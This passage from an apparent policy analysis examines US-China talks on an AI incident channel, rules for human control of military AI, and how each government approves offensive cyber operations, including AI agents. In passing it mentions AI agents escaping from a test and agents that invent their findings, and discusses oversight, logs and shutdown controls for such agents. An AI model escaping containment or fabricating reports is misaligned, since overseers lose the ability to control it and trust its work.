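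Outside experts disagree about what the channel should cover. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson includes deliberate attacks that use AI. The difference matters greatly for cyber operations because a channel limited to accidents would leave out everything a government's hackers do on purpose.

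The texts also require little of the governments. Both promise to exchange views and set up a channel, but not to send any particular warning through it or to answer one. The only date concerns the next exchange, so the channel has no deadline. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

### The military working group

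The Chinese text includes, outside its eight numbered points, a commitment by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Their working group on crisis communication met on 2 and 3 November.

This kind of arrangement is a confidence-building measure: it reduces misunderstanding without limiting what either side can do. For instance, if an American base in the Pacific lost power during a standoff over Taiwan, its commanders could ask their Chinese counterparts whether China was responsible. A quick denial might prevent a mistaken retaliation. But the denial might be a lie, so the Americans would still need their own evidence about the cause.

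The commitment in the September text mentions neither AI nor cyber operations. It is also an agreement between armed forces, so it would not clearly cover a civilian intelligence service that broke into a power company, even if the intrusion started a crisis.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent described the dialogue in more detail on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models and to use the channel for direct alerts about serious incidents. He also wanted them to discuss how to keep human judgment in control of the technology.

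Sharing test methods could help manage cyber risks. If a Chinese laboratory learned how AISI or an American company measures a model's ability to break into networks, it could test its own models before release. But the same knowledge would help a government choose a model for its hackers, and testing a model before release does not limit what an intelligence agency does with it afterwards.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

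These phrases would lead to very different rules. A rule for any military decision would cover an agent that chooses which server to search next. A rule for major actions would leave out reconnaissance, theft and probably pre-positioning, since none visibly damages anything. Even the broader rule might permit a campaign like GTG-1002, where people approved the move to exploitation and chose what to steal. Centrum.cz raises a similar question about conventional forces, which is whether a commander could approve a whole operation at the start or would have to confirm each strike.

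Bessent's account may also go further than the Chinese one. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account doesn't mention specific limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement released after the talks that included the agreement Bessent described. He may still have reported it accurately, since leaders often agree to more in private than they publish, but other governments can't hold Beijing to an agreement that only an American minister has described in public.

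Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He did not list any guardrails. Some reports have used the phrase "minimum guardrails", but it does not appear in the AI passages of the two September texts or in the reported Chinese account of Shenzhen. For now, there are only descriptions of the conversation, and no guardrails have been published.

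Later on 19 November, Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin, and the three presidents agreed on a joint declaration. Its four points, as printed by the Romanian outlet Gândul in *Summitul istoric SUA–Rusia–China s-a încheiat cu o declarație comună în patru puncte* (2026), concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel, the International Criminal Court and the danger of nuclear war. None mentions AI or cyber operations. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

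### Whether the dialogue and the channel exist yet

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) suggested in September that the White House meant the promised November exchange to be the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi did discuss AI there, so on that reading they kept the promise. English-language news coverage up to early December reports no separate session in which officials compared test methods or settled how alerts would work, though officials could have met without announcing it.

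There is also no public sign that the incident channel is working. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The channel could consist of little more than two telephone numbers, which governments have reasons not to publish. But companies and agencies would still need to know which incidents to report to the people staffing it, and neither government has announced any instructions.

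The channel falls short on each of the four parts of a credible mechanism. It has no defined rule, because neither government has published a definition of an incident or a duty to report one. Bessent and He can negotiate, but as a finance minister and a vice premier for the economy, they lack the authority to direct their countries' hackers. No published term provides for a penalty if one side stays silent.

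Detection is the hardest part to provide. Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. The channel would therefore work only if the government that knew about a failure chose to report it. A government could do so when a company's agents escape from a test, because it can blame the company and has little to hide, but it would be much less likely to report a failure in a secret operation. In the example of the agent that stops a port's cranes, the operators could warn the port's government only by admitting that they were inside its network, so the temptation to stay silent would be greatest when the victim most needed an explanation.

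TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding on military AI would operate or how anyone would monitor compliance. The 2024 nuclear statement has a clearer rule but also provides no way to check whether the parties follow it.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He argues that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each has reason to fear that a limit would help the other. He still sees value in the talks because they could help each government understand the risks.

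The two presidents are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, their fourth meeting of the year, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). They could discuss AI again there, but they have more urgent business. The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027, they are still arguing over rare earths, and in November the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, the subject the Chinese delegates had turned to in Geneva.

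## The American government's position: keep the lead and decide use at home

While the two governments work out what an incident channel might carry, each decides alone how its own hackers use AI. The American government wants to keep it that way. No single document sets out its full position, but its strategies and its conduct at the UN suggest that it wants to stay ahead in AI, use it in cyber operations, and make the rules for that use inside its own executive branch.

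### The case for keeping the lead

Supporters first cite what rivals already do. In February 2024 American agencies announced that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state, had broken into energy, water, transport and communications companies and had stayed in some networks for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was positioning itself for a crisis or war, which Beijing denies. The GTG-1002 case suggested in 2025 that AI could do most of the work in an espionage campaign.

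Members of Congress played out a combination of the two in a closed war game in 2026. According to a release from the House Committee on Homeland Security, the scenario had China cutting off Taiwan in the summer of 2027 while suspected Chinese hackers attacked American ports, freight railways and airports. Some attacks caused immediate disruption, and others seemed designed to keep access for later. Representative Michael McCaul, who led the members' participation, concluded that the country needed "a decisive American lead in the AI race". The exercise was scripted, so it is not evidence of what China would do, but its premise of intruders in transport networks matches what the agencies had reported.

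On this view, a limit on AI would bind only the side that obeys it. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that courts would make American companies comply with a treaty, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not have to. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. The argument is strongest where secrecy makes breaches hard to detect, and cyber operations are among the most secret state activities.

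Officials also consider cyber operations useful. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian for cyber policy, said in September 2026 that "the demand far exceeds the supply we have" (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). She described cyber operations as a way to deny an enemy its data before a physical attack, and as an option for leaders who would rather not use physical force. She also wants the Pentagon to become "an AI-first organization". If skilled labour limits how many operations a state can run, AI agents are an obvious way to meet the demand.

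The evidence that offensive operations work is mixed. On the day of the 2018 congressional elections, US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, cut the internet connection of a Russian company that ran propaganda accounts. President Trump later confirmed the operation. It briefly disrupted the company, but nobody outside government can show that it deterred anyone. More recently, Trump credited a cyber attack with cutting power during the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president. Experts told Otto's publication, CyberScoop, that the visible physical attacks could explain the outages. Whether offensive operations escalate conflicts is also disputed.

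### The March 2026 strategy

The administration turned these arguments into policy in *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), a document of a few pages organized into six "pillars". In the first, it promises to use the full range of defensive and offensive operations, to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks, and to make attacking the United States less worthwhile. The strategy does not mention China or Russia by name.

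In the fifth pillar of the strategy, the government promises to quickly adopt and promote AI agents in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption". Defence would cover an agent that finds and removes intruders from a federal network. Disruption is broader, and could include an agent that breaks into a foreign group's servers and wipes them. The only condition is the word "securely", which the strategy does not explain. The strategy also promises diplomacy to make agentic AI serve "global stability", but proposes no limits on the United States itself.

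Although the strategy's language is new, the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) notes that each pillar mirrors earlier government policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran, and the Threats* points out that Cyber Command has struggled to raise enough forces for its existing work, and questions whether it can support a war while running separate disruption campaigns. The staff shortage gives the command another reason to hand work to AI agents.

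### Is AI the kind of thing a treaty can limit?

Arms control treaties often cap the number of missiles a state may have, and inspectors count them to check compliance. Dodge and Hochberg call it a category error to treat AI this way. A missile is always a weapon, but the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign without changing in any way an inspector could count. In their account, states are really competing over the industrial base behind the models: chips, factories, electricity and talent. They want Washington to deny China these inputs for as long as it can and to stop discussing shared limits.

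The paper supports the government's general direction but is not government policy. It accuses both Washington and Beijing of the category error, and it faults the administration's 2025 AI plan for giving too little attention to China's political aims. The paper also discloses that Claude 4.7 largely wrote the part containing the argument, from ideas that came up in one author's conversation with it. That doesn't make the argument unsound, but the many figures around it need checking against other sources.

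The argument works well against a cap on the number or size of models, but much less well against rules about conduct. A ban on disabling hospitals, or a requirement that an officer approve every exploit, would apply to what a state does with a model, so it wouldn't matter that models are hard to count. The weakness of such rules is that a rival may be unable to see whether anyone follows them.

Denying inputs is difficult too. Dodge and Hochberg say that computing time cannot be inspected or capped, yet export controls require officials to find out who ends up with the chips. The failures they list include a February 2025 case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and a Reuters finding that at least eleven Chinese entities had sought access to such chips through cloud services. An export control that some buyers evade may still be worth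 having, because the United States doesn't restrain its own agencies in exchange for it, whereas a mutual limit that one side evades could leave the other side worse off than having no limit.

### Who has to approve an operation

If Washington sets its own rules for cyber operations, much depends on who must approve them. President Obama addressed this in Presidential Policy Directive 20, which he signed in October 2012. It was secret, but The Guardian published it in 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The directive required the president's specific approval for any operation likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States, or serious harm to its foreign policy or economy. Several departments reviewed proposals first, and military officers complained that any of them could stall an operation.

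In August 2018, Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, whose full text the government has not published. The Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said in 2020 that the memorandum lets the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive operations. The secretary can thus approve individual operations within bounds the president sets in advance. Press reports in 2022 described a revision under President Biden that kept most of the Pentagon's freedom. The precise bounds now in force are not public.

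Suppose Cyber Command wants to disable servers that a foreign military unit is using against American ports. From what officials and published doctrine disclose, the approval runs roughly as follows:

1. Planners identify the servers, say what effect they want, and estimate what else might fail.
2. Lawyers review the plan and the tools under domestic and international law.
3. Other agencies check whether the operation would interfere with theirs. An intelligence service might object that disabling the servers would cost it a source.
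4. The defense secretary, or a commander with delegated authority, approves the operation if it falls within the bounds the president has set. Otherwise it goes to the White House.
5. The unit carries it out, and the Pentagon informs Congress if the law requires it.

An AI agent fits the second step of this sequence badly, because a lawyer can review a tool before an operation only if the tool already exists. On AISI's Zero Energy range, the two OpenAI models built their own tools as they went, so a lawyer could have reviewed only a description of the agent and its goal beforehand.

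### Separate tracks for soldiers and spies

The laws that apply to an operation depend on whether it counts as military activity, espionage or covert action. Covert action, which is meant to influence events abroad without the American role being apparent, needs a written finding signed by the president. Congress long ago exempted "traditional military activities" from that requirement, and a 2018 law declared that clandestine military operations in cyberspace count as such activities. The same law allows Cyber Command to act against a sustained campaign of cyber attacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran.

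The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks for intelligence, works mostly under standing presidential orders. It doesn't need a finding for each network it enters.

| Type of operation | Who approves it | What Congress learns |
|---|---|---|
| Military cyber operation | The president, or the defense secretary within delegated bounds | The defence committees receive written notice within 48 hours if the operation is "sensitive", and regular briefings |
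| Espionage | Intelligence agencies under standing presidential orders | The law requires agencies to keep the intelligence committees informed of significant activities |
| Covert action | The president, in a written finding | The intelligence committees learn of the finding, normally before the action begins |

The law defines "sensitive" operations as military operations meant to cause effects outside places where American forces are already fighting, if they carry enough risk of side effects, retaliation, unwanted detection or loss of intelligence. Congress is usually notified after the decision, which helps it question an operation but seldom helps it stop one. At the end of 2019, Congress had to pass a law requiring the president to let the defence committees even read the rules in the 2018 memorandum.

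Espionage rules and military rules can both apply to operations in a single network. One officer has headed both the NSA and Cyber Command since the command's creation. NSA operators could enter a foreign port's network under espionage rules, and Cyber Command could later use what they learned to shut it down under military rules. An agent that can do both jobs would make it quicker to switch from one to the other, and officials would have to notice that the operation now needed a different kind of approval.

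### Whether a person must approve what an agent does

The Pentagon's public rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities from its scope. The current edition, from January 2023, requires designs that allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Because of the exclusion, the directive does not require this review for an AI agent that chooses which networks to target, though it may require it for a drone that chooses its own targets.

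The exclusion leaves other law in place, including the law of armed conflict and the approvals described above. The Pentagon's general AI principles, adopted in 2020, also call for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. None of these specifies which steps of an intrusion a person must approve.

In October 2024 the Biden administration published a framework that covered malicious software in which AI rewrites code without human oversight. It classed the use of such software as "high-impact" if the software might spread or damage critical infrastructure. Agencies had to assess the risks of high-impact systems, test them and train their operators. In January 2025 Trump ordered a review of policies made under Biden's AI order, including this framework, so the framework is not a reliable guide to what agencies must do now.

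Instead, the public has a description of current practice. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said on 12 October 2026 that his AI agents work on operating, defending and attacking networks, and that for now "all work" has a human in the loop. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the effort began in April with a few roles, including analysts who look for ways into a network. People check the agents' work every day, and commanders decide task by task what an agent may do alone.

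This is a sensible way to manage an unreliable technology, and it addresses some of the worry about agents that invent their findings. It is also explicitly temporary, since Eubank intends to give the agents more freedom as they improve, and he can do that without announcing it. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, told the same audience that fear should not hold back adoption, because hostile users would try to do harm whatever rules Washington wrote.

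### Mythos at the National Security Agency

The best-known account of an American agency using a frontier model for offence comes from unnamed sources. In early June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* relays that their work involved guiding the agency and adapting the model to particular uses. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment. The arrangement would be surprising because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was then in a legal dispute with the company.

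Retellings have made the report sound firmer than it was. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* keeps the caution in its headline, but readers could still infer that live intrusions had taken place. TechSpot and Paganini's *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (2026) both state that it was unclear whether the engineers took part in any. Both also report a claim that the model would help to infiltrate networks in countries such as China and Iran, which TechSpot attributes to one person and Paganini to two. That claim concerns what the model could do and doesn't establish that anyone has used it against China.

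The US government has been expanding its access to AI models. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order for a classified process to measure the cyber abilities of AI and a voluntary scheme for early government access to frontier models. The chairman of a House subcommittee described the order at a hearing two days later, transcribed in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). By August the NSA had a key role in the testing programme and its deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In May the Pentagon had also announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, that open its classified systems to their models, according to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*. The NSA, which breaks into foreign networks,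 may therefore see new models before the public does, though none of this proves offensive use.

### What happens to the flaws a model finds

An agency that finds a zero-day can tell the software's maker, who will fix it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to break into a rival's systems. Because American hospitals and banks run the same software, keeping the flaw secret leaves them exposed too. The government decides whether to disclose a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017.

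The agency that found the flaw reports it to a secretariat at the NSA, which alerts the other participating agencies within one working day. Those agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw and agree with the recommendation to disclose or keep it. If they disagree, they negotiate, and a review board drawn from several departments decides. The board weighs how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely a rival is to find the same flaw, and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence or military operations. An agency that objects can appeal to the National Security Council. If the decision is to disclose, the software's maker should normally hear within seven working days.

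In its first public count, the government said it had disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, but not how many it had kept. By comparison, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws with Mythos by early June 2026, according to TechSpot. The partners were looking for flaws to fix, and many of those they found may be useless to a spy. But a process built for dozens of cases would still struggle with thousands. Agencies could respond by deciding in batches or letting software sort the flaws, and either way they would give each one less thought.

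The charter also allows agreements with foreign governments or private partners to keep a flaw out of the process. It is not publicly known whether any contract for a frontier model contains such a restriction. AI strengthens the case for disclosure, because a Chinese model may find the same flaw within months of an American one.

### Private companies as operators

On 12 August 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that lets selected American companies break into foreign networks on the government's behalf. The memorandum, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), is public except for a classified annex. The targets are foreign groups that commit cybercrime against Americans or American interests. Companies may enter these groups' systems to collect information, or to disrupt or destroy the systems.

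A company first proposes an operation, perhaps using information from a private client such as a bank. Two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review every proposal and coordinate before either approves it. The company cannot act until it has written approval. The directors cannot approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law. If the company discovers it has gone beyond its instructions, for instance by entering an American's computer, it must stop and report the mistake. The departments may require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

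These rules are clearer than any the government has made public for its own hackers, but they don't address AI. Just Security notes that nothing in the memorandum prohibits AI agents, and the text encourages the government to automate parts of the programme. The duty to stop after a mistake works only if the company notices the mistake. A human team may realise it has entered the wrong network, but an agent working overnight could enter several more before anyone reads its log.

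The memorandum's definition of a target raises a particular problem with China. Under the memorandum, officials must assume that a group is independent of any government unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise, and the only groups excluded are those that belong to a government or operate "wholly" under its direction. An American company in the programme could therefore lawfully target a Chinese firm that hacks for a ministry and steals for profit on the side, and Beijing could see this as an attack on its own contractor. Because the memorandum places every operation under federal control, Washington could hardly claim that the company had acted alone. Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reported warnings about escalation and mistaken attribution the day after the signing.

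In the memorandum, the administration responds that American companies have skills and speed that the government has underused, that criminals do great harm, and that federal officials keep control throughout. This is a fair answer to the concern about private vigilantes. It is weaker on incentives, because a company that earns money from clients and contracts has reason to keep proposing targets, and a $1 million bond is small for a large technology firm. Companies also face risks. Mondaq's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Private-Sector Offensive Cyber Operations Against Transnational Criminal Organizations* (2026) warns that many of the intrusions involved remain illegal around the world, so an employee who is safe at home might be arrested abroad.

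Much depends on operating procedures that were due by 11 October 2026. The memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish them, and its public text sends the annual report to two White House officials and doesn't mention Congress. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026) judged in August that the details then missing would "make or break the effort". Just Security proposes that a senior official certify each AI system before use, that companies keep tamper-proof logs and a way to shut the system down, and that congressional committees be told about certifications and failures.

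### Secrecy, delegation and the signal to Beijing

Critics object that the public cannot judge rules it isn't allowed to read. Officials answer that disclosure would reveal to rivals where American agencies are looking and how they get in, and that committees of Congress see what is withheld from the public. That is a good reason to keep operations secret but a poor one to withhold general rules. The Pentagon publishes its policy on autonomous weapons without revealing targets, and it could likewise publish which steps of a cyber operation an AI agent may take alone. The most serious drawback would be that a rival could learn where American operators have to wait for approval and try to move faster there.

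People disagree about delegation for a different reason. Under the 2012 rules, a diplomat could warn that attacking a server in a friendly country would cause a quarrel, but the target might be gone before the discussion ended. The 2018 rules allow faster action, but a defense secretary may give less weight to diplomatic damage than a president would. AI agents add another step of delegation. The president delegates to the secretary, the secretary to a commander, and the commander to software that makes many small choices between human checks. Defenders of delegation can point out that the president still sets the outer bounds, but those bounds restrain an agent only if someone has turned them into limits it cannot cross.

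*Trump's New Cyber Strategy Is Catnip for Beijing* (2026), a Foreign Policy article carried in part by QOSHE, argues that Washington legitimises China's own aggressive conduct by making offence its main means of deterrence. It adds that cyber tools rarely stay with their makers. In February 2026 a court sentenced a former employee of an American defence contractor to more than seven years in prison for supplying a Russian broker with malware linked to an espionage campaign against iPhones.

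Volt Typhoon was inside American networks years before this strategy, so the administration's defenders can persuasively argue that the strategy did not prompt Chinese operations. But a government that advertises its own disruption of foreign networks will still find it harder to rally other states against China's. Chinese officials would also still have trouble telling a carefully approved American operation from a reckless one, because they can read the strategy's promise to use AI agents for disruption but not the rules meant to restrain those agents, which are either classified or unwritten.

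## The Chinese government's position: United Nations rules and state sovereignty

China's government has said a lot publicly about the rules it wants for cyberspace, but very little about how it runs its own cyber operations. Its diplomats call for new rules negotiated at the United Nations, respect for each state's authority over its own networks, and human control of military AI. American investigators accuse hackers working for the government of breaking into the power, water and transport companies that such rules would protect.

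### Sovereignty and rules made at the UN

The Chinese government starts from the principle that a state has authority over the networks on its territory, much as it has over its land. *China's Positions on International Rules-making in Cyberspace* (2021), a paper from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, argues that governments should not use networks to interfere in another state's internal affairs or undermine its national security. The paper also opposes stealing important data from another state's critical infrastructure, whereas the 2015 UN norm covers only damage and disruption. By the paper's standard, an intruder who copies a power company's network diagrams has done wrong even if the company's systems keep working normally.

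The position paper that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued in July 2026 is narrower. It says that no country should "sabotage" critical infrastructure, but it doesn't mention stealing data from it. The ministry may have wanted a shorter text, but the newer wording would let an official defend pre-positioning by arguing that it isn't sabotage.

Both papers call for the UN to write the rules. The 2021 paper proposes new legal instruments for cyberspace and urges states to be cautious about applying the law of armed conflict there, because doing so could turn cyberspace into a battlefield. Rules for fighting can make fighting look normal, but this law also forbids armies to attack a hospital's computers during a war, so too much caution could remove that protection without preventing the war.

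Beijing's best argument concerns American conduct. The 2021 paper complains that some states treat cyberspace as a "new battlefield" and build alliances and rules of engagement around it. The 2026 paper adds that the taboo on cyber warfare "has been openly broken" and that AI lowers the threshold for attacks. Neither paper names a country, but Washington publicizes its offensive operations. A government targeted by them has good reason to want limits that bind both sides equally.

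The 2026 paper also objects to private companies taking over the role of governments. It doesn't mention Anthropic, but three months earlier the company had decided for itself which organisations could use Mythos.

American critics see other motives. Remler argues in *Red Lines* (2026) that Beijing favours the UN because it can build coalitions of developing countries there and exclude non-governmental organisations. Wong and Fedasiuk concede in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026) that China's engagement may have been "more performative than substantive", but they expect it to win Beijing influence anyway. Such motives don't make the proposals wrong, since every government prefers forums where it is strong. A more serious weakness is that China can block any text in the UN's cyber forum, so calling for rules there doesn't commit it to any limits on its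 own agencies until it accepts them.

### Human control and the quarrel over chips

In December 2021 China submitted the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) to the UN conference on conventional weapons. China's disarmament ambassador called it the country's first proposal on military AI, according to Xinhua (2021). The paper asks major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI and warns against an arms race. It calls for people to control weapon systems and be able to suspend them at any time, and for governments to hold back technologies whose premature use could have serious consequences.

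The paper never mentions cyber operations, where its demand for suspension "at any time" would be hard to meet. If an AI agent planted malicious software on a machine with no internet connection, the operators could not send that machine an order to stop. To comply with the Chinese text, a state would have to build an expiry date into the software or refrain from such operations.

Xi returned to these themes in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The initiative says AI should remain under human control, opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' affairs, and supports discussion of an international AI body within the UN. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 adds practical steps, such as testing models for risk and sharing information about threats. Remler describes state sovereignty as the organising principle of both. Neither document sets rules for how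 intelligence agencies may use AI agents.

Chinese officials tie restraint to access to technology. The 2021 paper on military AI calls on states to remove "man-made barriers" in science while regulating weapons, and the 2026 paper condemns the deliberate cutting of supply chains. In April 2026, after Washington accused China of taking intellectual property from American AI laboratories, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the charge "utterly groundless". Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) reports that he told the United States to stop coercing China over technology. In this view, an agreement that froze AI capabilities while American chip controls remained would make China's disadvantage permanent.

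The objection is weak against a rule about conduct, because a country can promise not to enter the control systems of a rival's waterworks without needing any chips or giving up any computing power.

China hasn't made ending the controls a condition for talks with Washington. In September 2026 Guo said China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI while treating the UN as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A month later Foreign Minister Wang Yi proposed that the two countries discuss global rules and standards, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

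### Who directs Chinese operations

China has not published an equivalent of the American approval rules, and none has leaked, as the 2012 American directive did in the Snowden documents. Outsiders have to infer how the Chinese system works from official announcements, American court records and material from contractors.

| Body | Place in the system | Known or alleged role | What remains unclear |
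|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Force | Answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs | Military cyber operations | Who may approve an attack in peacetime |
| Ministry of State Security | Civilian intelligence service with bureaus across the country | Espionage, partly through contractors | How much freedom the local bureaus have |
| Contractors | Private companies that sell to the military, spies and police | Hacking tools, intrusions and stolen data | Which intrusions an agency ordered |
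| Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Communist Party body that Xi heads | Policy on the internet and data | Whether it reviews any operations |

The Cyberspace Force took its present form in April 2024, when Xi dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, cyber and electronic warfare. The defence ministry said the new force's job was to protect the country's networks and counter intrusions. The official strategy printed in China Daily's *International strategy of cooperation on cyberspace* (2017) had already promised to speed up the development of a "cyber force" and, in the next passage, supported UN rules for state behaviour. Those aims are compatible, and Washington also builds forces while endorsing norms, but the strategy left open what the force might do abroad.

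More is public about the contractors. In August 2026 American authorities seized domains belonging to two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. Prosecutors say that a group called QTFY ran them, that a company in Nanjing employed the group, and that its customers included the Ministry of State Security and the armed forces. Blaze Media's *China’s hackers are hiding in plain sight* (2026), an opinion column that summarises the court records, lists NASA, the Federal Reserve, hospitals and power companies among the targets, but notes that the public evidence does not show a breach at every one. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) describes a campaign that lasted several years and relied on compromised internet-connected devices.

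Six weeks later the FBI seized seven more domains, this time ones used by tools it links to Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing security firm. *US Seizes 7 Domains Used by China-Linked Hackers to Target Critical Infrastructure* (Zhang, 2026) reports that one tool had scanned a power company in South Carolina, though the filings do not establish a break-in. The FBI had already dismantled the firm's network of more than 200,000 infected devices in 2024, and the Treasury had sanctioned the firm in January 2025. The firm's tools evidently stayed in use despite these penalties, since investigators found one on a server in March 2026.

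How tightly the Communist Party controls such companies is disputed. Remler argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse a request, because the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to assist intelligence work. Even with that power, officials may not direct everything a company does. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a contractor whose internal files had leaked a year earlier. The prosecutors said the firm carried out some intrusions on request and others on its own initiative, then tried to sell the results to dozens of security and police bureaus. They said it charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into.

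If that picture is accurate, a promise by Xi to restrain AI agents would have to cover firms that profit from finding targets before anyone asks them to. Beijing could not easily avoid responsibility by blaming those firms. CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)*, an entry in a legal database run by the NATO-accredited centre behind the Tallinn Manual, quotes China's view that no state may knowingly let its territory be used for harmful cyber activity. By that standard, China would have to act against a contractor once it knew what the firm was doing, even if no agency had ordered the work.

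### The duty to report software flaws

Chinese rules also give the government early knowledge of software flaws. Since 1 September 2021, companies that provide network products in China have had to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The report must identify the product and version and describe the flaw and its likely effects. The rules encourage but do not require independent researchers to report flaws. They also restrict publication before a fix exists and forbid anyone to share an undisclosed flaw with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

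The official purpose is defensive. A ministry that learns of a flaw quickly can warn hospitals and banks, and the rules require companies to fix their products and inform users. This is consistent with the 2021 cyberspace paper, which says suppliers should promptly notify users of serious flaws. But two days is often too short to write and distribute a fix, so the government may hold a list of usable zero-days while users remain exposed.

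Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso's 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, provides the most detailed evidence on where the reports go. They found that the industry ministry shares reports with China's national computer emergency centre, which in turn shares flaws with its partners. Those partners included a regional office of the Ministry of State Security and a security company with past links to military hackers. In 2022, Microsoft had suggested that the rules might help explain why Chinese state groups were using more zero-days.

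This evidence shows how spies could receive the reports, but not that a particular company's report led to a particular intrusion. The rise that Microsoft saw could have other causes, such as more investment in research. The government seems to take the duty seriously. In December 2021 Chinese media reported that the industry ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months. One of the company's engineers had found the severe Log4j flaw, in software used worldwide, and told the software's maker without promptly telling the ministry.

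Unlike the American disclosure process, the Chinese rule requires private companies to report flaws they find in their own products. AI could greatly increase the number of flaws reported. If a Chinese firm checks its code with a model and finds 500 flaws in a weekend, it must report them all before it has time to repair more than a few.

### Volt Typhoon and the American infrastructure intrusions

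The strongest evidence that Beijing does not refrain from targeting infrastructure is Volt Typhoon's long presence in American networks. According to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), the group's known intrusions began in mid-2021 and reached networks on the American mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. In May 2023 Microsoft judged with "medium confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis. American agencies later reached a similar conclusion with high confidence.

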